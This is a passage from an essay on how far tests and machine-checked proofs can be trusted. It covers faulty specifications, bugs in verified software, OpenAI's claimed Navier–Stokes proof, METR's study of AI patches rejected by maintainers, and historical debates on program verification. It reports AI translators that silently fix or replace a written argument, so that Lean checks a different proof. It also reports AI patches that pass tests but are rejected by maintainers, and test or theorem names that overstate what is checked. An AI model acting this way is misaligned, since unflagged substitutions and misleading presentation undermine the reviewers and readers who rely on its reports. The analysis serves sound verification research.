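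Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faulty references. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 entries with a faulty specification or supporting definition. These included 13 of the 17 entries whose fault made the specification weaker, and 21 of the other 64. Proving a program correct is easier when the specification requires too little, just as a weaker mathematical statement is easier to prove, so this kind of fault is more likely to go unnoticed.

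Some problems also require proofs that nobody knows how to write. Two CLEVER problems depend on open mathematical conjectures, one of them about prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such primes, so nobody can prove that a program searching for the next one will always finish. Tests can still check the program's output against the known Fibonacci primes.

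### Where verified software has failed

Faults in verified software tend to lie outside the part that the proof covers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years running compilers on randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved the correctness of its middle end, the optimisation stages that rewrite a program to make it faster. The paper reports that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" from CompCert (quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, 2019). The faults in CompCert were in its unverified front end.

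In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. According to a passage from the paper that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the faults were in the specifications, auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network. The team found no faults in the verified protocols in more than eight months of work.

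A specification for such a system can guarantee too little or too much. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT teaching notes, gives the example of whether the specification requires the system to carry out each request at most once. Without that requirement, a system could meet its specification and still charge a customer twice if a network fault made a payment request arrive twice.

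Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte restores the original. In a 2026 test described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent look for faults. The agent's tools ran the program on more than 105 million automatically altered inputs, a method called fuzzing.

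Fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, partly because the Lean language prevents most such errors even in unproved programs. But it found two other faults, both of which a 156-byte archive could trigger.

The first bug was in lean-zip's archive reader. The agents had proved theorems about compression but none about this reader. A ZIP archive records the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the actual file. An archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

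The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each memory request of this kind. If the size listed in the archive is $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the largest number the runtime can store in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes into that space. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The theorem about restoring the original didn't cover either fault, because it applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed itself.

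### Choosing between more tests and a proof

Let $L$ be the loss from a failure, $p_v$ the chance that the code a proof would cover causes one, and $p_u$ the chance that anything else does, including the specification, the surroundings and the tools. If both chances are small, the expected loss is about $L(p_v + p_u)$. A proof at a cost of $C$ removes only the first part, so it pays for itself if

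$$L\,p_v > C.$$

Suppose a failure would cost $1 million, with $p_v$ at 0.5% and $p_u$ at 2%. The expected loss is $25,000, and a proof would save $5,000 of it. If spending the same money on testing the surroundings would halve $p_u$, testing would save $10,000 and be the better choice. If a failure would cost $100 million, the proof would save $500,000, and the developer could probably justify doing both.

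For short functions, most of the cost $C$ now comes from writing and reviewing the specification rather than from the proof, because a model's specifications are still less reliable than its proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues proved all 1,325 theorems a second time for a recorded $643 by trying a cheaper model first. For a whole project, Vero suggests that a developer can't yet count on getting a complete proof.

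Proofs also take more work when the specification changes. If the shop's designers decide that an empty shop should show one page, a developer who relies on tests has to change one expected result, while a developer with a proof has to revise the postcondition and the invariant and then repeat the proof. In a large project, a change to one function can also invalidate proofs about others. File formats, cryptographic functions and mathematical procedures are better candidates for proof because their specifications rarely change.

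SampCert, for example, generates the random noise that protects individuals' data in an Amazon service. The noise must follow an exact mathematical distribution, and a small deviation would be hard to detect by testing. According to slides from Lean (2026), SampCert's developers wrote more than 12,000 lines of proof. They also wrote their own program to extract the final code, so they have to trust that extractor instead of Lean's compiler.

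A proof contributes less when more of the surrounding system is unverified. An online shop consists mostly of databases, payment services and web pages, so proving `page_count` correct would leave nearly all of the shop's possible failures in place. Ordinary tests and a few generated ones are probably enough for that function. For a compression library, it makes sense to prove the compression code correct and fuzz the archive reader.

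Developers who are unsure about verification can try it on existing code before committing to it. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work. The agents also found real faults in a drone's autopilot, which developers could fix even if the project didn't maintain the proofs.

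## What a checked proof shows about the written proof beside it

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in two forms, a 166-page text for people to read and a formal proof for Lean to check. The problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns the equations that engineers use to describe flowing liquids and gases. Lean accepted the formal proof, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's theorem is true. But this doesn't establish that the theorem answers the question mathematicians had in mind, or that the 166-page text is correct.

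### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The equations describe the forces on a fluid of constant density. With $u$ for the velocity, $p$ for the pressure, $\nu$ for the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ for any force from outside, they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\,\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. Mathematicians call this a blow-up.

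The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow that blows up, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it in motion within a limited region. A vortex forms and gets thinner and faster. When the time left before the blow-up falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed in the vortex rises about a hundredfold and its volume shrinks about a millionfold. Kinetic energy depends on the volume times the square of the speed, so the energy of the vortex falls about a hundredfold, and the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

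Any flow of constant density satisfies the first equation if $f$ is defined as the sum of the left side. The hard part is keeping $f$ smooth, because individual terms in the sum grow without limit as the blow-up approaches and must cancel almost exactly.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the Lean version and check it.

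The Lean version is the main reason mathematicians believe the theorem. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). But according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the Lean code compiled as expected and the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

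Compiling the code was only the first step in the audit that the Riemann Hypothesis proof went through two months later. NPR's article doesn't mention any replay in independent checkers, and in the same month Trail of Bits showed that a fault in Lean could make it display a nonsensical proof as correct. OpenAI did publish instructions for repeating the check, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. The best support from outside OpenAI may come from a critic, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. His team checked parts of the code for mismatches with the text, and he still thinks that the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

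### The force that the official problem allows

Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem statement in 2000. It offers four alternatives, and proving any one of them counts as a solution.

| | Fluid in unlimited space | Fluid in a pattern that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| Without an outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth. | A | B |
| With a smooth outside force allowed, a flow can break down. | C | D |

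OpenAI proved C, and D follows from the same construction. Howlett reports in *Scientific American* (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*) that many experts had been working on the problem without a force. They wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, and they think a blow-up that needs a specially designed force exploits a loophole in the wording.

The objection has a logical basis, because C is not the opposite of A. If A is false, some flow breaks down without a force, and C is true because a force of zero is allowed. But C can be true when A is true as well:

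$$\text{not A} \implies \text{C}, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \text{C} \;\not\Longrightarrow\; \text{not A}.$$

OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves open whether an unforced fluid can blow up. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. According to Howlett, they showed that the blow-up disappears if the force is removed, and that the force has to be unlike anything in the real world. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the most important problem remained open even though the Clay problem was settled.

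Other mathematicians see nothing odd about including a force. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for building such forces, told Howlett that every fluid we know of is subject to some external force. That justifies studying the forced equations, though it doesn't make this particular force realistic.

OpenAI's defenders can answer the charge of a loophole by noting that the theorem meets the official wording. Howlett agrees that the theorem unambiguously solves the problem as Fefferman formulated it. He also writes that the language model found and exploited the loophole, but OpenAI's account suggests that people chose to try it, because the company gave alternatives A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. In its announcement, OpenAI also described the force openly, named the alternative it had proved, and said it did not intend to claim the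 prize.

This differs from Erdős problem 124, where the published question had probably lost a condition by mistake. Fefferman listed the forced alternatives explicitly, and they had been public for 26 years. Lean can't settle which version matters more, because each is a legitimate statement that can be formalized correctly.

A proof of the unforced version may already exist. On 20 November, the day he released the Riemann Hypothesis proof, Alpöge also posted a 79-page paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They claim that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. If they are right, A is false and C follows again, this time with no force. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming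 that their formal statement matched the real problem, either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes their result as stronger than OpenAI's. The claim is stronger, but in late November the public evidence for it was weaker.

### Where the text and the Lean proof differ

Lean's kernel does not use the 166-page written proof, so the proof's presentation cannot affect the result of the check. For the same reason, the check gives a reader no direct evidence about any line of the text.

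The gap would matter less if the Lean proof followed the text closely. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared them in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found at least two places where the proofs differ. They state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

One difference is in a lemma about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function $F$ whose average is zero, the lemma solves the equation

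$$N\varphi = F, \qquad N = (\sqrt2-1)\,\partial_1 + \partial_2,$$

and limits how large the solution $\varphi = N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives can be. Write $\|G\|_r$ for the largest value that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The two versions are

$$\text{text: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

To control $m$ derivatives of the solution, the text needs four extra derivatives of $F$ and the Lean proof needs five. The Lean proof assumes more about $F$, so its result is weaker and doesn't establish the bound in the text.

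The written bound can be checked by hand. Split $F$ into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers $k$, with larger $k$ for faster oscillation. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave for $k$ has a size of at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation divides the wave by a number that may be as small as a constant times $1/(1+|k|)$, which costs one power of $1+|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives costs $m$ more. What remains is

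$$(1+|k|)^{\,m+1-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

The number of pairs $k$ with a size near $r$ is roughly proportional to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = r^{-2}$ over all whole numbers $r \ge 1$. That sum is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a cruder count that leaves a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs a fifth derivative. The text appears to be right here, and the Lean proof proves a weaker result. All the related Lean code that Bastounis and colleagues examined uses five extra derivatives, so the formal proof evidently doesn't need the sharper bound.

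The other difference is more significant because it changes the argument as well as the bound. Near the end, the written proof must show that two solutions of the same problem are equal. It takes their difference $w$ and bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius $R$.

| | Written text | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound depends on | $B_R$, a measure of the size of $w$ within the ball | $B_R$ and also $A_R$, a measure of how steeply $w$ changes there |
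| How it controls the operations that recover pressure from velocity | A published theorem about these operations | A simpler property of them, together with an inequality that involves one more derivative |
| When the bound holds | At almost every moment | At every moment |

Neither bound clearly follows from the other, so a reader who wants to verify the written bound still has to follow the written argument and look up the theorem it cites.

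Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, and it reported the differences in a little over three minutes. They had already told the model that they suspected a mistranslation of that passage, so its agreement is weak evidence. Their own comparison of the formulas and the code is stronger, and anyone can repeat it. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the problem only after two weeks of detailed checking.

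The same report says OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. According to Hindustan Times, the company explained that its models may have come up with two different proofs. This is plausible and doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it would mean that no machine has checked the written proof.

It is less clear that OpenAI had promised anything else. Its code repository describes the Lean files as formalizations of "the results presented in" the text. The differences don't contradict that description if "results" means only the main theorems, but if it includes the lemmas, the description is wrong for at least one of them. Many readers probably assumed it included the lemmas, since OpenAI released the text and the code together as one proof.

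The written proof matters because it is the only version most mathematicians could learn from. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A student who spends months on the text should know that its steps have not yet passed the kind of check the theorem did.

### How a wrong proof becomes a right one

In the Navier–Stokes lemma, the text seems to be correct even though Lean checked something else. A deliberately simple example from Bastounis and colleagues shows that this need not be so. The theorem is that

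$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for } x \ge -1.$$

According to the written proof, $p$ has roots $-1$ (twice) and $1$ (once), so $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is at least 0 for $x \ge -1$ because neither factor is negative there.

Both claims are false. At $x = 0$, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals $-1$, and the factor $x-1$ is also $-1$. The double root is 1, so the right factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true, because a square is never negative and $x+1$ isn't negative for $x \ge -1$.

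The researchers gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the right roots and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A proof of this kind can be as short as:

```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
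```

The line that begins with `have` states the factorization, and the command `ring` verifies it by algebra. A faithful translation would have put `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` on that line, and `ring` would have failed, exposing the mistake. But the model corrected the mistake while translating, so Lean never checked it.

A model can also replace a correct argument. In another example, the theorem is that the trace of $A^2$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative if $A$ is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of $A$ can differ from zero. The model's Lean proof kept the original matrix and used its symmetry directly:

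$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2) = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}a_{ji} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 \ge 0.$$

Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the shorter one.

The AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. The system isn't rewarded for following the written proof closely, so the Lean proof may differ from it. If the written proof contains an error that breaks the argument, the system can succeed only by departing from it. A system that is better at mathematics will repair more of these errors, so its success is weaker evidence that the written proof is correct.

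The repair is welcome to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It does harm when a teacher uses the result to mark a student's proof, or when a journal treats it as a review of the manuscript. Both need to judge the written argument, and the Lean proof is an answer to a different task.

### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their proof rests on a textbook passage that they constructed for the purpose. Suppose an author has a numbered list of polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with whole-number coefficients. For some entry $e$ on the list, the author defines $n_e$ as the smallest number $n$ for which

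$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. For $p_e = x_1 + x_2 - n$ it doesn't, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ solve the equation for every $n$. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage in that case. The researchers prove that with at least nine unknowns $x_1, \dots, x_k$, no algorithm can decide for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists. Even an algorithm that could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of telling whether any given program will ever stop, could not do this. They also construct an endless series of increasingly hard versions, which is the basis for the quoted claim.

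The theorem establishes a valid limit on a translator that must handle every such passage and always reach a definite verdict, but it is much less relevant to ordinary mathematical texts.

An author who defines "the smallest number such that" normally has to show that such a number exists. If the text includes an argument for this, the translator can formalize it and let Lean check it. Checking a given proof is a routine computation, even if the proof was hard to find. If the text includes no argument, the translator can report a gap without settling whether the number exists. The theorem applies only to systems that may not report a gap as a third answer. Human referees routinely report such gaps, and no referee could decide every case in the constructed family either.

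An impossibility result about all cases doesn't establish how common the hard cases are. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will stop, yet a verifier can prove that the loop in `page_count` always ends. Bastounis and colleagues don't show that passages like theirs are common in real papers.

Their example does reveal a practical danger. They wrote a Lean version of the passage for $x_1 + x_2 - n$ that compiles even though $n_e$ doesn't exist. It uses the function `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes $n_e$ to be 0 and $r_e$ to be 1, and accepts the algebra. A translator can avoid this by using `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists. The gap in the text then becomes an unfinished proof, which an auditor can see.

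### Checking the text one step at a time

To learn whether a written proof is right, a checker has to translate its steps and not just its conclusion. Each step becomes a small formal claim that what the author asserts follows from what the proof has already established. An AI system then tries to prove or refute every claim separately, and it may not replace one step with another that works better. For the wrong proof about the cubic, the result would look like this:

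| Written step | Formal claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The roots give the factorization. | $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$ for every $x$ | False at $x = 0$, where the two sides are 1 and $-1$ |
| Neither factor is negative. | $x-1 \ge 0$ and $(x+1)^2 \ge 0$ for every $x \ge -1$ | False at $x = 0$, where $x-1$ is $-1$ |
| So $p(x)$ is not negative. | If both claims above hold, then $p(x) \ge 0$ for $x \ge -1$. | True |

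The last step follows from the others and reaches a true conclusion, so only the separate results reveal the errors.

This method depends on translating every step faithfully, and a translation can still repair a mistake in the written proof. LeanSide, a method that checks written proofs step by step, changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%). Incorrect steps were therefore about eleven times as likely to be translated unfaithfully.

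Across all 1,155 steps, only 3.5% of the translations were unfaithful. But the incorrect steps, which the check is supposed to catch, made up a tenth of the material and more than half of the unfaithful translations. An unfaithful translation doesn't always turn a wrong claim into a true one, so 18.8% is an upper limit on the share of errors that LeanSide hid by repairing them.

Small error rates also add up in long proofs. If each correct step has a 1.7% chance of an unfaithful translation and the chances are independent, all the steps in a proof of 100 correct steps are translated faithfully only about 18% of the time. Most of these errors would do little harm by themselves, but somebody has to find them before the result can count as a check of the text. As in program verification, a step can fail without being wrong, because the search may have stopped before finding a proof or the author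 may have left out details that any specialist would supply.

Adding another AI system to judge faithfulness helps only if that system is reliable. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta claimed in 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. A Lean user who went through one of the books found no target statement without a fatal error.

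Another approach is to translate the finished Lean proof back into English and compare it with the original text. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may also be unfaithful, and that someone still has to compare the two arguments. They are right, but a developer could publish the back-translation in place of the original text. Readers would then have a description of the argument that Lean checked, though it might contain mistakes.

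Matching only the lemmas, and not the steps inside them, would take less work. If Lean proves each lemma exactly as the text states it, every numbered result in the paper is certified, and any remaining error must be in the text between those results. For the lemma about the torus, OpenAI would only have to add a Lean proof of the bound with four extra derivatives. For the pressure bound, it could formalize the written version or change the text to match the code. People would then have to compare at most a few hundred short statements with their Lean versions, instead of comparing 166 pages of argument with a much larger body of code.

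### Manuscripts by the hundred

Even this comparison takes time. Hansen's team spent two weeks before it noticed the first mismatch. The supply of AI-written mathematics is also growing quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them formalized. A team that spent two weeks on each would need almost 28 years.

When a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a specialist can start with the formal statement and find out fairly quickly whether the proved result is the one in the title. The text may still contain errors that the model corrected only in the code. Without a Lean proof, the reader has only the written argument, and graders are worst at judging fluent arguments from a language model. When a single announcement covers both kinds of manuscript, readers can easily come to trust all the results as much as the formally checked ones.

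It would help to label each manuscript with whether Lean has checked the main theorem, who compared the formal statement with the original question, and which lemmas in the text have their own Lean proofs. For most of the formalized papers, OpenAI could produce the list of lemmas automatically, putting each lemma beside the Lean theorem closest to it and leaving a blank where there is none.

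## What tests and proofs leave to human judgment

A checked proof settles whether a theorem holds, provided the formal statement is faithful to the theorem. For a software patch, correct results aren't enough. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether the patch breaks something elsewhere and whether the next programmer will understand it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would also satisfy maintainers.

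### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had merged. They weren't told where any patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

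The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had once merged them all. METR therefore treats 68% as the benchmark for a good patch and adjusts the models' scores accordingly:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with a patch that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

A model that satisfies the maintainers on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

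METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68, the baseline acceptance rate for human patches, gives about 56%, which is why METR concludes that roughly half of such AI patches would not be merged even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers. This adjustment is imprecise because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted share between about 48% and 70%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

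The gap has more than one cause, judging by the reasons for rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. These were false accepts that better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

The study has several limits. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. The newest model tested dates from 2025. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included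 only models that were the best available when released.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one, which supports the assumption. But *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 22 of the 95 tasks in these three projects for tests that may be too strict, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

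### Turning review comments into tests

Tests can cover some of what reviewers ask for. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. A contributor wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of the output. The first version did this but changed a public format that other programs relied on. A reviewer objected, and the contributor added an optional parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are left out, and another that programs written for the old format still work.

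He and colleagues built 303 repair tasks around requirements of this kind. They used language models to extract the requirements from real review comments and recreate each one in a different project with a planted fault. Each task has a functional test for the fault, a separate test for the reviewer's requirement, and two reference repairs, one that passes both tests and one that passes only the functional test. People inspected every task that passed automatic screening.

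Four models attempted each task twice, once with the reviewer's requirement in the instructions and once without. The table shows how many of the patches that passed the functional test violated the requirement.

| Model | Requirement stated | Requirement left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 79.2% |
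| All four | 34.3% (221 of 644) | about 49% |

Stating the requirement reduced violations, but about a third of the working patches still violated it. Stating it also made the models somewhat less likely to fix the original fault. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the functional test fell from 71.6% to 61.7%, perhaps because the model had more to get right. Such differences are uncertain because each model had only one attempt per condition.

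These rates don't apply to ordinary patches, because He and colleagues chose only tasks where a natural repair could violate the requirement. They also discarded review comments that were too vague to test or that concerned naming, formatting or documentation. Software can check formatting, but a reader still has to judge whether a name is helpful.

### Why some requirements have no machine check

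Some requirements depend on facts about the world. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) mentions SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals, which works if it produces the chemical. A proof could show that such a program follows its rules of chemistry, but only laboratory experiments can show that the rules are right. Similarly, a proof could show that a payroll program correctly multiplies hours by the wage it is given, but not that the wage is up to date.

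In other cases, people haven't agreed on the goal or haven't stated it. *Formalization of QFT?*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, discusses a Lean proof about quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for elementary particles. The proof shows that the simplest kind of field satisfies five axioms from a textbook. But physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. Under an older definition, most of the axioms obviously hold for this field. The textbook's version also doesn't fit the fields that matter most in fundamental physics. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the chosen definition, but physicists have to decide whether that definition is the one they want.

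Qualities such as clarity are hard to check for a different reason. A program can count the lines in a function or the comments above it, but a model in training could improve those numbers without making the code any clearer. Mathematical proofs also have qualities that are hard to check this way. *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) praises Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions because other mathematicians understood it within days. Within a week, they were working with her to extend it to 24 dimensions. A proof checker would also accept a correct proof that nobody could learn from.

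Finally, a statement may be precise but use concepts that nobody has yet defined in a formal library. This was normal in 2020, when Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* described Lean. Mathlib then covered most of the first two years of an undergraduate degree. Three mathematicians had defined perfectoid spaces, a recent invention in geometry, but they needed more than 3,000 other definitions to do it. They could do little with the result because Lean still lacked much of the mathematics needed to state interesting questions about these spaces.

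The lack of libraries is the obstacle that has shrunk fastest. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom said algebraic geometry had until then been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics.

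The mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even if all the concepts are already in the library. At three working days per page, formalizing the Stacks Project would take one person about a century.

The announcement is still a company's account of its own work. Lean can confirm that the proofs are valid, but people have to check that thousands of definitions and theorems match those in the Stacks Project. The fatal errors in Meta's textbook translations are a reason for caution. If the Stacks definitions are faithful, mathematicians can use them to state and check new results that they couldn't before. But the definitions would not help anyone develop a formal test of whether a proof is illuminating.

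### An old dispute about proving programs

In 1979, long before AI systems wrote code, De Millo and colleagues predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using it in other work, and that a proof alone is not enough. They thought proofs about programs could never earn trust this way because they were too long and dull for anyone to read.

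They also raised two logical objections. First, a program starts from an informal wish that somebody has to turn into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that step. Second, a proof that the program matches its specification is worth less if the two are not independent. In practice, developers change the program after reading the specification, and the specification after seeing the program fail.

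Readers replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a vote cannot decide which. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said the paper made excellent observations but presented a false choice between ignoring verification and expecting far too much of it. Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software, agreed with the paper. He considered mistakes in specifications more serious than ordinary bugs because they often required extensively rewriting the system.

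The prediction has turned out to be wrong. De Millo and colleagues gave the payroll of the French railways, with more than 3,000 pay rates, as an extreme example of a messy specification. Mehta reports that researchers in France have since used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. AI agents have also verified whole projects in the Vero benchmark. People no longer need to read a formal proof to trust it, because a kernel can check it, as happened with the Riemann Hypothesis.

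The two logical objections have held up better. Looking back in 2019, Lipton asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" The step from what someone wants to a specification is still informal, and the lack of independence matters more now that one model can write both the program and its specification.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof could guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He reasoned that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is part of a physical machine, and we can learn how a machine behaves only from experience.

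Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists responded in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a goal that nobody in the field had. Fetzer answered that leading researchers had written as if proofs could provide certainty, and that he objected only to pursuing verification in the false belief that they could.

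Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the literal claim that nobody can verify a program. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program provably meets it, so verification is possible. But meeting such a specification guarantees nothing about what the program does, so the refutation doesn't answer Fetzer's concern about performance.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise argued that a proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and that whether the model fits the real machine is a separate question. Engineers face the same question when they use mathematics to design a bridge, and the mathematics is still useful. Models of computers are unusually reliable, he argued, because people design the machines to behave like the models.

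Barwise saw a greater problem in the program's surroundings, because a full proof that a computer system works would need a model of the environment and the users, including what they believe and want. He pointed out that many bugs arise from situations the designers failed to anticipate. The fault in lean-zip's archive reader is an example. Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee how a physical system will behave, but a proof can remove many of the ways the system could fail.

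### How presentation gets back in

A machine check depends on a specification $S$ that somebody has to approve, and people have to answer the questions it doesn't cover. With $t$ for the task, $c$ for the content of the answer and $p$ for its presentation, the full decision is

$$\text{accept} \iff m_S(t, c) \text{ passes and } h(t, c, p) \text{ approves.}$$

Here $m_S$ is the machine check and $h$ is the human verdict on everything else. If nobody can override the machine check, an answer that fails it is rejected, however persuasive the accompanying message is. But presentation can still influence the decision in four places.

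A misleading test name can affect which tests people write. If an AI system submits a patch along with a test named `test_all_page_boundaries`, a busy developer may assume that the test covers every boundary and not add a test for the one it misses. The patch then passes, and nobody can tell from the result that the name led the developer to leave a boundary untested.

Presentation can also mislead people when they approve a specification, as inaccurate comments did in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. In Lean, a theorem's name and the text beside it can overstate what it proves.

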